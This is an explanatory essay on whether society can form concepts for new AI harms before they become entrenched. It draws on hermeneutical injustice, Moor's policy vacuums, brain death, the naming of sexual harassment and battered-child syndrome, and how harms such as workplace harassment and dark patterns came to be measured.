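# Can society form concepts for new AI harms before those harms become entrenched?

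## How a harm can exist before there is a concept for it

A harm concept is a category that lets people recognise separate injuries as instances of one kind of wrong or damage. People often suffer the injuries before they have the concept. In the late 1960s an American woman, Wendy Sanford, became depressed after the birth of her son, and both she and her husband blamed her for it. A friend took her to a feminist consciousness-raising seminar, a meeting at which women compared their experiences, where she learned about postpartum depression, a medical condition that is not the mother's fault. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) retells the episode from Susan Brownmiller's account. Sanford was already ill before she had a category that let her see her illness as something that also happened to other women.

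People now suffer harms from artificial intelligence (AI) that they may be no better able to describe than Sanford was able to describe hers. The question is whether a society can form concepts for such harms before they become entrenched. A harm is entrenched when habits, investments, institutions or laws depend on the practice that causes it, and the practice has become hard to change.

An injury becomes a concept that people can act on in three steps, though not always in this order. People give the harm a name. Researchers or officials find a way to measure it, so that they can tell how common it is and whether it is growing. The harm then gains recognition in law, meaning that a court, statute, regulator or treaty treats it as grounds for a claim, a penalty or a duty. A harm concept is *settled* when it has a shared name, agreed criteria for what counts, a working measure and recognition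 in law. A settled concept may still have determined opponents.

### Harm, word and concept

A harm, a word for it and a concept of it are three separate things. The harm is the setback, which in Sanford's case was the depression and the blame that came with it. A word is only a label, while a concept lets people tell which cases belong together, which do not, and what that implies about how to treat them. *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* quotes a list by the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus that also treats language and concepts as separate resources for knowing things, alongside procedures for approaching the world and standards for judging what people report.

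A person can understand a harm and still lack the words to make others understand it. Goetze's example is the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who knows that the man stalking him is dangerous but cannot convince his partner or the police. Conversely, the American doctors and philosophers of the 1970s described in Clinton's *Defining Death Anew* (2025) all had the phrase "brain death" but disagreed about which patients it covered. A new word may therefore help very little, depending on what was missing.

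Goetze also raises Wittgenstein's doubt about whether one person can have a concept alone. Someone who invents a private term for her experience cannot be sure she applies it to the same thing each time. She needs other people who use the term and agree, at least tacitly, on public signs that it fits. If that is right, a sufferer's private label is at best the start of a harm concept.

### Missing concepts and ignored ones

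Why did Sanford lack the concept? The philosopher Miranda Fricker's answer is about power. Fricker (2006), in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, argued that unequal power can distort a society's shared means of understanding social experience, and that some groups suffer a distinctive injustice as a result. She called it hermeneutical injustice, "hermeneutical" meaning "to do with interpretation". In outline:

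1. A group has little part in the activities that shape shared meanings, such as politics, journalism and academic work.
2. The shared stock of concepts therefore has a hole where that group's experience ought to be.
3. A member of the group tries to make sense of an important experience, to herself or to someone else, and fails because of the hole.

In Fricker's account, a missing concept is only a background condition until someone needs it to make sense of their experience, which is when the injustice occurs. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, a university employee who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed.

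Several philosophers objected that people in such positions often do have the concepts they need, and that more powerful people ignore those concepts. Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), used the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where members of dominant groups refuse to acknowledge tools of understanding that marginalised people have developed from their own experience. Her example is the trial of Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A real example comes from post-war Britain, where Black migrants from the Commonwealth correctly saw themselves as claiming rights they already held as British citizens. This understanding did them little good with the many white Britons who thought the issue was whether to accept them at all.

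Part of this dispute is about the word "collective". José Medina took Fricker's "collective resource" to be the union of all social groups' concepts, so that a gap in it is a concept nobody has. Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson took her to assume a single stock of concepts on which everyone depends, which would make it impossible for a marginalised group to understand something that others do not. Fricker replied in 2016 that she had meant the intersection of the groups' concepts, meaning those that nearly anyone can use and expect nearly anyone else to understand. A concept can be missing from this intersection and still be familiar to some people.

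This clarification seems to succeed, and Sanford's case supports it, since the feminists at the seminar had the concept she lacked. But it is also a large concession to the critics, because a gap in the intersection may exist only because the listener lacks the concept. It left open whether people who understand their own experience but cannot get others to understand it suffer the same injustice as people who do not understand it themselves. Goetze argues that they do, because in both situations an important experience is unintelligible at the moment when it matters, and then sorts the cases by who has the concept.

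| Goetze's term | Who has the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effacement | Nobody | Harassed women before the term "sexual harassment" |
| Isolation | Only the person affected | The last survivor of an Indigenous culture, whose neighbours cannot follow what hunting means to him |
| Separation | Another group, but neither the person nor her own group | Sanford before the seminar |
| Ghettoization | The person and her own group | Black Commonwealth migrants in post-war Britain |
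| Exportation | The person and another group, but not her own | Sanford explaining her depression to an unreceptive husband (imagined) |
| Obstruction | The person, her group and some others, but not certain powerful groups | Sanford as an activist, facing people who resist the idea (imagined) |

Only effacement requires someone to invent a concept. In separation, the concept exists and has to reach the person who needs it. In the other four, the speaker has the concept and her listeners have to take it up.

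The two accounts therefore recommend different things. If the trouble is a real gap in concepts, bringing affected people together to compare experiences and work out a concept will help. So will listeners who suspect that a speaker struggling to explain something makes sense but lacks the words. Fricker treats that alertness as a virtue of individuals. If the trouble is that listeners refuse concepts, they will refuse new ones too, so the remedy has to make listeners more receptive. In *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, Medina argues for a shared duty of responsive listening across many publics, each containing several voices. Elizabeth Anderson, whose criticism Goetze discusses, thinks individual virtue is about as adequate here as private charity is against mass poverty. She would integrate social groups and give them fair representation in politics, academia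 and journalism.

The accounts also imply different histories. If the main obstacle is a missing concept, most of the delay should come between the first injuries and the name, and recognition should follow fairly quickly once the name is in circulation. If the main obstacle is refusal to accept the concept, the affected group should have a name early, and the long delay should come between that name and the law. A single harm could show both delays. Refusal is sometimes correct, because some proposed concepts are confused or combine cases that should be kept separate. Goetze's good listener tries to understand an unfamiliar concept before criticising it, and helps to spread it only if it is well formed.

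### Policy vacuums and conceptual vacuums

A concept may also be missing because a technology is so new that nobody has formed one, not even the powerful. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor argued that we should expect this to happen repeatedly with computers. He thought computers were special because of their "logical malleability", meaning that people can shape them to perform any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations. New capabilities will therefore keep arriving and giving people new choices, often with no adequate policy to guide them, which Moor called a policy vacuum.

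Moor argued that a conceptual vacuum often lies behind a policy vacuum, so writing a policy may not be enough. His example was the protection of computer programs. Is a program property, or is it more like an idea, which nobody owns? If it is property, is it the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, or a process, which patents protect? Is the machine-readable version a copy of the human-readable version? The answers partly determine what the facts are, because they determine when two programs count as the same program. Until somebody answers these questions, nobody can count the unlawful copies, so measuring the harm also depends on having the concept.

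Moor thought that only some wrongs involving computers are of this kind. Stealing office computers, for instance, is ordinary burglary. The hard cases come later, when computers have become part of an activity and the question changes from how well they do the job to what the job is. His example was the 1984 American presidential election, in which television networks used computer projections to announce the winner while voting was still going on in more than half the states. Nobody had miscounted anything, but the projections probably affected who went to vote. The question was no longer whether computers count votes efficiently, but what a fair election is.

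What makes all this worse is that computer operations are mostly invisible. Moor distinguished three forms of the problem:

- *Invisible abuse.* A programmer at a bank diverted to his own account the fractions of a cent left over when the bank rounded off interest.
- *Invisible programming values.* SABRE, the reservation service of American Airlines, sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. The simulator that trained the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could not produce simultaneous, independent malfunctions, because of an assumption its programmers may not have known they were making. The real accident involved exactly such malfunctions.
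- *Invisible complex calculation.* Mathematicians proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. Anyone could check any part of the work, and nobody could check all of it.

A concept is harder to form when the people harmed don't notice that anything bad has happened. In Fricker's case, Sanford at least knew that she felt wretched. A traveller whom SABRE had steered to a worse flight had no bad experience to compare with anyone else's at a meeting. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues similarly that profiling by present-day AI can deplete the resources people need to interpret and evaluate what happens to them, so that an injustice becomes hard to discover at all.

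Moor's essay illustrates its argument with examples but doesn't show how often a policy problem turns out to be a conceptual one. Invisibility can also be temporary. Braniff, a rival airline, learned of the bias in SABRE and sued over it. Moor also observed that computers are good at uncovering hidden information if someone knows where to point them.

### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

"Conceptual vacuum" covers several different problems. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, distinguish three ways a technology can disrupt people's existing concepts.

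A *conceptual gap* is a situation in which no existing concept describes a new thing or lets people judge it.

A *conceptual overlap* occurs when several existing concepts fit a new thing and imply different rules for it. Moor's computer program, half expression and half process, seems to be one. Hopster and Löhr's example is love between humans and robots. A sufficiently convincing robot can love someone if love is a matter of behaviour, but perhaps not if love requires certain intentions and feelings. This choice could affect whether the law should allow a registered partnership with a robot, and Hopster and Löhr expect the robot industry to favour the behavioural reading because it stands to gain.

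A *conceptual misalignment* occurs when an existing concept still applies but no longer serves the values or purposes behind it. In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and described them as "digital minds". The DAIR Institute, a research group, replied that such language ascribes agency to the systems and so draws accountability away from the companies that build them. Hopster and Löhr interpret this reply as a charge of conceptual misalignment. On their reading, people can easily apply the word "agent" to these systems, but doing so defeats one purpose of the word, which is to find out who is responsible.

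A gap calls for a new concept. An overlap calls for a choice between old ones, or a decision to keep both in different domains. With a misalignment, people may need to revise an old concept or defend it against a new use. A search for newly coined words would therefore find many of the gaps but miss most overlaps and misalignments. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, warn that one person may see a gap where another sees an overlap, and that overlaps can be harmless or even useful. They consider misalignments the hardest to notice because everyone goes on using the concept without difficulty.

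### Brain death

Hopster and Löhr's example of a gap is a state that mechanical ventilators made possible, in which the heart keeps beating after the brain has stopped working. Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors could treat death as one event because the heart, lungs and brain failed together. The brain dies without blood, and breathing stops when the brain fails. The clinical overview *Brain death* reports that in 1959 the French physicians Mollaret and Goulon described patients in what they called *coma dépassé* ("beyond coma"). These patients had no brainstem reflexes or electrical activity in the brain and could not breathe unaided, but their hearts kept beating on a ventilator.

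That was a description, and it did not tell anyone what to do. Were the patients alive? Would a doctor who switched off the ventilator be killing them or letting them die? Could a surgeon take their organs? Nickel (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, sets out an account on which such uncertainty is itself a harm, because it prevents people from knowing their own and others' obligations. (He also considers a weaker version, which makes an exception for innovations that are "for the best".)

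When Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in South Africa in December 1967, no country had a law on brain death. He kept to the older concept of death, in which a person is dead once the heart has stopped. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* recounts that he invited the state's forensic pathologist into the operating theatre, had the ventilator turned off, and waited until the donor's heart had shown no activity for five minutes.

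In May 1968 surgeons at the Medical College of Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he arrived at the hospital. His family had not consented, and sued for wrongful death. Later that year a Harvard committee led by the physician Henry Beecher proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as death. Its criteria were no brainstem reflexes, no spontaneous breathing and a flat electroencephalogram. In 1970 Kansas passed the first American statute to recognise brain death. The Virginia surgeons won their case in 1972, on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for the American states, followed in 1981. Under it, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. According to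 Clinton it is now the law in thirty-seven states, and *Death pluralism* reports that at least 83 countries have protocols for determining brain death.

Nine years passed between the first description of brain death and the Harvard criteria, and two more before the first American statute. Brain death is a status, not a harm, but it meets the same four conditions as a settled harm concept: a shared name, criteria, bedside tests, and a place in the law.

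There has never been general agreement on brain death. In the 1970s some writers held that only the complete destruction of the brain counted as death. The philosopher Robert Veatch held that the permanent loss of consciousness was enough, even in a patient who still breathed. Most required the loss of function in the whole brain. The philosopher Richard Roelofs pointed out that whether brain death *is* death is a separate question from whether doctors should treat it as death, and that the second could be answered before the first. The drafters of the 1981 act took a similar approach and deliberately avoided the philosophical question.

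Clinton thinks this is why the argument keeps coming back. An attempt to revise the act began in 2020, failed to reach consensus, and has been on hold indefinitely since 2023. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains that New Jersey lets people with religious objections opt out of the brain-based definition. Still, the act made the law uniform, which was its drafters' main aim. A society can evidently write workable rules for something before agreeing on what it ultimately is, although the lack of agreement may cause problems later.

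The Harvard committee's main stated reasons were the burdens that treatment placed on patients, families and the health system, and the transplant programme at the University of Kansas Medical Center had asked for the Kansas statute. The people who needed the new concept were also well placed to create it and to have legislators adopt it. That may explain much of the speed with which it was adopted, though a single case cannot prove it.

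In *Socially disruptive technologies and epistemic injustice* (2024), Hopster argues that the conceptual gaps that interest philosophers of technology are closely related to those that interest Fricker, and that conceptual overlaps and misalignments can also leave marginalised people without adequate means of understanding their experience. A disruptive technology may enlarge the conceptual resources of some groups and diminish those of others. Tucker's family sued for wrongful death, a category they already had, and lost because the court accepted a category that physicians had proposed only four years earlier.

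## How harms get their names

The doctors who introduced the concept of brain death had journals, hospitals and a Harvard committee through which to circulate it. Most people who suffer a harm have no such channels, and to each of them the experience looks like private bad luck. Before they share a name for it, people usually have to compare cases in some setting, somebody has to propose a label, and the label has to get publicity. Then people who took no part in those discussions have to start using the label for things in their own lives, or it remains jargon.

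### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) gives the best-known account of how one person's injury becomes a legal matter. One of its examples is a shipyard worker who installs asbestos insulation and for years assumes that men in his trade simply become short of breath. *Naming* happens when he comes to see his breathlessness as an injury. *Blaming* happens when he holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible, believing both that someone did wrong and that something could be done about it. *Claiming* happens when he takes his complaint to the company he blames and asks for a remedy. A dispute begins if the company refuses, stalls or offers less than he asked for, and only some disputes reach a court.

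Cases drop out at every stage, most of them early. People don't notice that they have been injured, or they notice and blame nobody, or they complain to their friends but never to the person responsible. Felstiner and colleagues argued that the legal reforms of their time, such as waiving court costs and creating small claims courts, help people who have already got as far as a dispute. They suspected, without figures to prove it, that these reforms might increase the inequality they were meant to reduce if social position affects who gets that far.

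Unnoticed injuries are hard to count, because asking a worker about his breathing may make him notice a problem. The article suggests a way around this when researchers know how much injury to expect. Suppose that 30 per cent of people exposed to a certain dose of radiation will develop cancer, but only 10 per cent of those exposed know they are ill. Two thirds of the sick have then not reached even the first stage, recognising the injury. Researchers could compare the education of those who know with that of everyone else exposed, to see whether education helps explain who knows. For most social harms, nobody knows what rate to expect, so this method won't work.

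"Naming" here is something one person does, perhaps silently, and it does not require society to have a term for the harm. But a term in general use gives people a reason to reconsider something they had put down to bad luck or their own failings.

### Sexual harassment, 1974–75

In the autumn of 1974 Lin Farley, a radical feminist and former Associated Press reporter, was teaching a course on women and work at Cornell University. There was little to read on the subject, so she had the class talk about their own jobs. Every woman there had left or lost a job at least once because of how men behaved towards her. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) recounts the story.

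Carmita Wood, whose case Fricker later made famous among philosophers, then came to Farley's office for help. She was 44, had four children, and had resigned as assistant to a Cornell professor after the strain of fending off his advances made her ill. New York State had refused her unemployment benefit because it considered her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". Farley and two friends who had joined her at Cornell, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, realised that they, Wood and the students had all had similar experiences. According to Sauvigné, none of them had ever told anyone.

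Wood had already got further than most people in her position. She thought that the professor had injured her, and she had asked the state to accept this as a good reason for leaving. The state either had no category that made it a good reason or would not use one. By April 1975 she could explain the wrong clearly, comparing her boss's conduct to bad lighting, poor ventilation and other workplace hazards. This makes it harder to argue that she could not understand her own experience, although by then she had been talking to Farley's group.

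The label took some weeks to settle. On 3 April 1975, Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné announced a new organisation, Working Women United, in a press release titled *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*. The release uses "sexual harassment" once, in the sentence about the ruling against Wood, and elsewhere uses "sexual intimidation" and "sexual abuse". The local newspaper headlines in Baker's notes also differ. The *Ithaca Journal* used "intimidation", the *Ithaca New Times* used "sexploitation", and on 18 April the *Cornell Daily Sun* used "sexual harassment".

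Farley also testified that April before New York City's Human Rights Commission. WFAE's *The Woman Who Popularized The Term 'Sexual Harassment'* (2017), a radio interview with her, presents the hearing as the point when the term spread beyond academic and feminist circles. Eleanor Holmes Norton, who headed the commission, wanted the city's affirmative action programmes to cover the issue but needed statistics, and there were none.

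On 4 May about 275 women came to a community centre in Ithaca for a "speak-out", a meeting where women could describe their experiences and nobody was to challenge them. About twenty testified. The organisers kept the press out so that the women could speak freely. The transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), records some of them naming what had happened to them. Connie Korbel, who worked in Cornell's personnel department, said that she could not remember a job without sexual harassment, and that she had only become aware of this while listening to Farley's introduction. Kate Harps, a secretary, said that after she stopped dating her boss, he objected to her typing, her clothes and her arriving thirty seconds late. She had thought the trouble was her own inability to cope with him.

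Harps's complaint did not fit the existing categories. When a friend took it to the university's director of personnel, the director asked whether the boss was touching Harps. The boss was not, so the director took no interest. He had a concept of groping, but he either had no concept of a boss using his power to punish a woman for turning him down or did not want one.

In August the *New York Times* ran Enid Nemy's *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work* in its family and style section, and more than a dozen other newspapers reprinted it. The article reported the results of a questionnaire that the Cornell group had given to women at the speak-out and to members of a civil service union in Binghamton who had not encountered the issue before. Of the 185 who replied, more than 70 per cent had experienced some form of sexual harassment. Many of the respondents had chosen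 to attend a meeting about harassment, so the figure does not show how common it was. About a third had ignored the harassment, and in three quarters of those cases it continued or got worse. Of the women who complained through official channels, more than half found that nothing happened. Some of the attrition that Felstiner and colleagues describe may therefore have happened because people sensibly judged that complaining would not work.

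The term then spread unevenly beyond the people who first used it. In August 1976 the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's organisations. Baker reports that every group that replied had received calls about sexual coercion at work, but none had a programme to help the callers. Women were taking the problem to organisations that dealt with rape or with employment, and it did not fully fit either category. After *Ms.* magazine put sexual harassment on its cover in November 1977, the Alliance received a flood of calls. British newspapers used the term from 1975 but treated it as an American matter, according to Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment*, and British women's groups and trade unionists took it up in the late 1970s.

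Even when a harm has a well-known name, people may not apply it to their own experience. Later surveys found that most women who report conduct that fits researchers' definitions of sexual harassment do not call it that.

### Who coined the term?

Accounts differ on how the phrase "sexual harassment" was coined. Baker credits Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné with coining it together while they were preparing publicity for the speak-out. Farley told WNYC, a New York radio station, in 2017 that she had brainstormed with colleagues, that nobody could find the right phrase, and that she chose the closest she could find. Blakemore writes in *Until 1975, 'Sexual Harassment' Was the Menace With No Name* (2018) that the women considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on the phrase as a group. WNYC's *The Invention of 'Sexual Harassment'* (2019) reports that "five to eight women" were in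 the room, while CapRadio, a Californian station, reports that Farley coined the term at the New York hearing.

The press release of 3 April 1975 makes it unlikely that the phrase was coined at the hearing. Blakemore dates the testimony to August, but that cannot be right, because Farley told the speak-out in May that she had recently testified. The remaining accounts could all be true if the group tried out phrases and one member pressed for the one that stuck. Many people have instead credited the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon with the whole idea, but her book on the subject came out in 1979. Before then, she was one of the few people who answered when Sauvigné wrote to women lawyers to find similar cases.

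Others were already dealing with the same harm without the phrase. In December 1973 Mary Rowe gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a report on what she called the "minutiae of sexism". Rowe (1973) observed that most of these incidents were so petty that people might not identify them, but that together they kept women out of good jobs. According to Swarthmore College, her reports led to a university policy against harassment seven years before the federal guidelines.

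Women were also already suing. Paulette Barnes lost her job at a federal agency after refusing her boss's sexual advances, and a court had ruled against her by August 1974, before Farley's class had met. Three of the six plaintiffs in the leading early cases were Black women, and Baker argues that knowing the law on racial harassment helped them to see sexual advances at work as discrimination too. They extended a related concept instead of waiting for a new one. So people can bring legal claims over a harm before it has a public name. But five of the six trial courts that ruled on such cases between 1974 and 1976 rejected the claim.

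### The battered child

An infant whose parent is breaking its bones cannot tell anyone, so somebody else has to notice the pattern, and doctors eventually did. In 1962 the Denver paediatrician Henry Kempe and colleagues, including a radiologist and a psychiatrist, published *The Battered-Child Syndrome* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. It told doctors to suspect violence when a young child's injuries did not match the parents' story.

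Doctors described the injuries of abused children long before they had a name for the condition. The French forensic doctor Ambroise Tardieu published a study of cruelty to children in 1860. In 1946 John Caffey, an American paediatric radiologist, described infants who had both bleeding around the brain and unexplained fractures in their arms and legs. The papers that followed, listed in the medical humanities journal Hektoen International (2022), had cautious titles. Silverman's 1953 title referred to "unrecognized skeletal trauma", and Woolley and Evans's 1955 title to lesions "resembling those of traumatic origin". The name "battered-child syndrome" came in 1962, sixteen years after Caffey's paper.

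X-rays partly explain why it was radiologists who identified child abuse. An X-ray can show several fractures at different stages of healing, which means that the child was hurt more than once, whatever the parents say. *Diagnostic Imaging of Child Abuse* notes that imaging may give the first sign of abuse in a child who seems to have an ordinary illness. But doctors had had X-rays since the 1890s, and many had examined bruised children themselves.

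The sociologist Stephen Pfohl looked for the rest of the answer in the organisation of medicine. In *The "Discovery" of Child Abuse* (1977) he gave several reasons why ordinary physicians had not made the diagnosis:

- Many did not know that abuse was a possible diagnosis.
- Many could not believe that parents would do such a thing.
- They regarded the parents as clients to whom they owed confidentiality, and feared that the parents might sue.
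- They did not want to hand a case over to the police and courts, which would take up their time and remove it from their control.

Most of these obstacles were smaller for radiologists, who studied X-rays and seldom met the family. Pfohl added that radiologists stood to gain, because theirs was a low-ranking speciality and finding a deadly new condition brought it closer to the work of saving lives. Calling the condition a *syndrome* also helped, because it presented the parents as people who needed treatment and kept doctors in charge.

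Pfohl's point about distance from the family is persuasive, and it fits Tardieu, since a forensic doctor does not have the parents as clients either. The point about prestige is weaker. It explains why radiologists might have wanted the discovery, but they had Caffey's evidence for sixteen years and were slow to say plainly what it meant. Pfohl would reply that they needed allies and found them in Kempe's paediatricians and psychiatrists.

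In *The Making and Molding of Child Abuse* (1991), the philosopher Hacking accepted that people had done many of the same vile things to children a century earlier. But he held that the present idea of child abuse had not existed then, and that its definition had kept changing since. Victorian campaigners fought "cruelty to children", which they did not treat as a medical problem. In his view, the injuries went unnamed partly because nobody yet grouped them as the new name did. Pfohl's account instead suggests that abuse was a definite thing all along, which doctors failed to report.

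The two explanations are easier to reconcile than they look. A fractured arm was the same injury in 1860 as in 1962, and Pfohl can explain why doctors kept quiet about it. What else should count as abuse is a separate question, which X-rays could not settle. The idea of abuse began with battered babies and within a few years covered much more.

Between 1963 and 1967 every American state passed a law on reporting child abuse, usually after paediatricians had lobbied for it. The last of these laws came only five years after the article. Pfohl noted that no organised group stood to lose from the campaign. The laws also suited victims who could not name, blame or claim anything for themselves, because doctors and other professionals now had a duty to speak up for them.

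### Names from victims and names from experts

The people affected named the harm themselves in Ithaca, while experts named it in Denver. The Ithaca group needed women who were willing to talk and a place where they could do so without their bosses. Someone tore down posters in local factories advertising the speak-out, and Farley told the audience that some of the speakers were risking their reputations and their children's treatment at school. The group also had some luck, with a journalist among its founders and a sympathetic official in New York. It did not need proof in advance, but its evidence was testimony, which was easy to dismiss as a series of personal quarrels, as several judges did.

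The Denver route needed someone who saw many cases, evidence that did not depend on anyone's word, and a profession that people trusted. It did not need the victims to know that anything was wrong, which is a large advantage for harms like the bias in the SABRE reservation system, where travellers had no bad experience to compare. Someone with access to the records has to find such harms, and the people with the best access may be those who caused them.

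Each route leaves people out. X-rays revealed the abuse of some children, but *Diagnostic Imaging of Child Abuse* notes that imaging can document physical changes in only a relatively small share of abuse and neglect cases. A neglected child may have normal bones. The children and their parents also had little say in how the syndrome was defined.

Names that victims coin can reflect mainly the experience of those who organise. The campaigners of the mid-1970s concentrated on supervisors who demanded sex in return for a job or a promotion. Women who went into mining and construction often faced male co-workers who tried to drive them out with abuse and sometimes violence. In Baker's account, these women pressed for a wider concept, covering what lawyers now call a hostile environment. Earlier campaigners had not entirely overlooked such women, since waitresses and a factory shop steward spoke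 in Ithaca, but the women in mining and construction still had to do much to widen the concept themselves.

The labels "battered child syndrome" and "sexual harassment" spread partly because they used ordinary words and a stranger could tell roughly what they meant. "Battered" was vivid and "syndrome" sounded scientific, and the combination outlasted "the maltreatment syndrome" and clumsier alternatives. Sauvigné thought that her group always got press coverage easily because their issue had "sex" in its name. But the word also meant that some of the coverage was jokes. "Harassment" may also have helped because the law already recognised racial harassment, though nobody seems to have chosen the word for that reason.

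People could use the term "sexual harassment" without agreeing on what caused it. Farley blamed patriarchy, and Freada Klein of the Alliance criticised her for leaving out class and race, but both used the term as they argued in print. It was also meant to cover everything from remarks to forced sex, so that women with different stories could see they were talking about the same thing. By 2017 Farley thought this breadth had become a weakness. In her WNYC interview she complained that "sexual harassment" had become a polite phrase that let people avoid hearing what a boss had said or done, and she wanted women to give the details.

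## How a named harm becomes measurable

The breadth of "sexual harassment", which Farley came to regret, also makes it hard to count. The term alone does not settle which events to include or whom to ask about them. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the New York official who wanted statistics in 1975, needed somebody to decide these things first. Getting from a name to a number takes five things:

1. *A definition* of what the harm is.
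2. *Criteria* for deciding whether a particular event is a case of it.
3. *An instrument* for finding cases, such as a questionnaire, a medical test or a piece of software.
4. *A denominator*, meaning all the people, websites or conversations in which a case could have occurred.
5. *A rate*, which is the number of cases divided by the denominator, usually over a stated period.

A different choice at any of the first four changes the fifth, even if nothing in the world has changed. A database of AI incidents can usually provide only a count, without a denominator.

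### The first surveys of sexual harassment

In 1976 about 9,000 readers of *Redbook*, an American women's magazine, answered its questionnaire about sexual harassment at work, and 88 per cent said they had experienced it. *The Incidence and Prevalence of Sexual Harassment in Workplaces and Educational Institutions*, a review by a task force, calls this the first known survey, although the Ithaca group had handed out a questionnaire a year earlier. *Redbook* readers chose whether to reply, and those who had been harassed had more reason to. When a naval officer put the same questions to a random sample of women on his base in California and in the nearby town, the figure was 81 per cent. Self-selection may therefore have added only a few percentage points, though a sample from one base and one town is weak evidence.

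The next large survey produced a figure about half as high. In late 1979 a congressional subcommittee asked the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that guards against improper practices in federal employment, to find out how common harassment was among federal workers. The board's *Sexual Harassment in the Federal Workplace* (1981) criticized most earlier surveys, including *Redbook*'s, for relying on small or self-selected groups. No two had defined harassment in the same way, and most had asked about a whole lifetime, which strains memory.

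The board instead surveyed a random sample of more than 23,000 employees, including men, and 85 per cent replied. Everyone was given the same list of seven kinds of "uninvited and unwanted" sexual attention, from remarks to actual or attempted rape, and marked those they had experienced at work in the past 24 months. By this measure, 42 per cent of women and 15 per cent of men had been harassed.

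The shorter period probably explains much of the fall in the figure, and age may also have contributed. According to Marfice, who wrote about a later repeat of the *Redbook* survey, most of the 1976 respondents were in their twenties or early thirties. Among federal employees, 53 per cent of women aged 25 to 34 reported harassment, compared with 22 per cent of those aged 55 or over.

Even within the board's own data, the rate depends heavily on the criteria and the denominator:

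| What one counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| All employees who had experienced any of the seven behaviours | 25% |
| Women who had experienced any of them | 42% |
| Women, leaving out those who had experienced only the "less severe" ones (remarks, looks, pressure for dates) | 30% |
| Women who had experienced actual or attempted rape or assault | 1% |
| Women who said that unwanted sexual attention was a problem where they worked | 15% |

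The last row may explain a 1991 Roper Organization poll that the task force thought completely at odds with every other survey. In the poll, 73 per cent of working men and women said there was little or no sexual harassment at work. Roper asked how much harassment there was, while most of the other surveys were about what had happened to the respondent. Federal workers also gave much lower figures when asked about their workplace.

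Widening the criteria can have an even larger effect. The task force cites a 1984 study in which 30 per cent of undergraduate women had experienced harassment by a professor. It reports that the rate among undergraduates approaches 90 per cent when researchers also count sexist remarks.

Once researchers have a fixed instrument, they can follow a harm over time. The board's 1987 survey again found that 42 per cent of women reported experiencing the listed behaviours, although federal workers had by then become readier to call certain behaviours harassment. Asking about behaviours rather than about "harassment" partly protects a rate from changes in how people use the word. The next survey found 44 per cent (Government Executive, *Sexual Harassment Continues*, 1996). The figure was 21 per cent in 2016 and 17 per cent in 2021 (Government Executive, *Fewer Federal Employees Are Reporting Sexual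 Harassment in the Workplace*, 2023). By then the list had grown to twelve behaviours. A longer list should catch more cases, so it cannot explain the fall, but other changes in the questions might. The board also wants more research on whether working from home affected the 2021 figure (Merit Systems Protection Board, *Sexual Harassment in Federal Workplaces 2021 Update*).

### Dark patterns

In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for tricks in websites and apps that make people buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. He also named particular types, such as "confirmshaming", which means wording a refusal so that the user feels ashamed to choose it. Other researchers revised and extended his list, but they worked mainly from anecdotes and examples sent in by users, so nobody knew how common the tricks were.

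Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, set out to count them on shopping websites:

1. They started from a list of 361,102 popular websites. Software picked out the shops, and they kept the 19,455 that were in English. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, then found product pages on 11,286 of these.
2. A second crawler behaved like a customer. On 53,180 product pages it tried to choose a size or colour, put the product in the basket and go to the checkout, and it saved the text it met on the way.
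3. This produced about 13 million pieces of text, or 1.3 million without the duplicates. Software sorted them into 10,277 clusters of similar wording.
4. One researcher picked out 1,768 clusters that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers then examined 200 of these to check that they would judge them alike. Their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. After the team had settled the disagreements, one researcher went through the rest.

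Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 dark patterns, of 15 types, on 1,254 sites, or 11.1 per cent of the shops they examined. They call this a lower bound, with good reason. They looked only at text, so they missed most tricks that work through colour or layout. Hidden charges tend to appear at the checkout, which the second crawler reached from only 66 of 100 product pages in a test. Popular sites were also more likely to have dark patterns, so the share of shopping trips affected is probably higher than the share of shops.

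But that figure is a lower bound only for someone who accepts the criteria. Nearly three quarters of the 1,818 instances were low-stock warnings, countdown timers, or notices about what other customers were doing, any of which may be true. To find the false ones, the researchers revisited sites every four hours for five days and could see, for instance, whether a timer had started again. They found deceptive patterns on 183 sites, or 1.6 per cent of those crawled. Anyone who regards a true warning about stock as useful information might prefer that rate.

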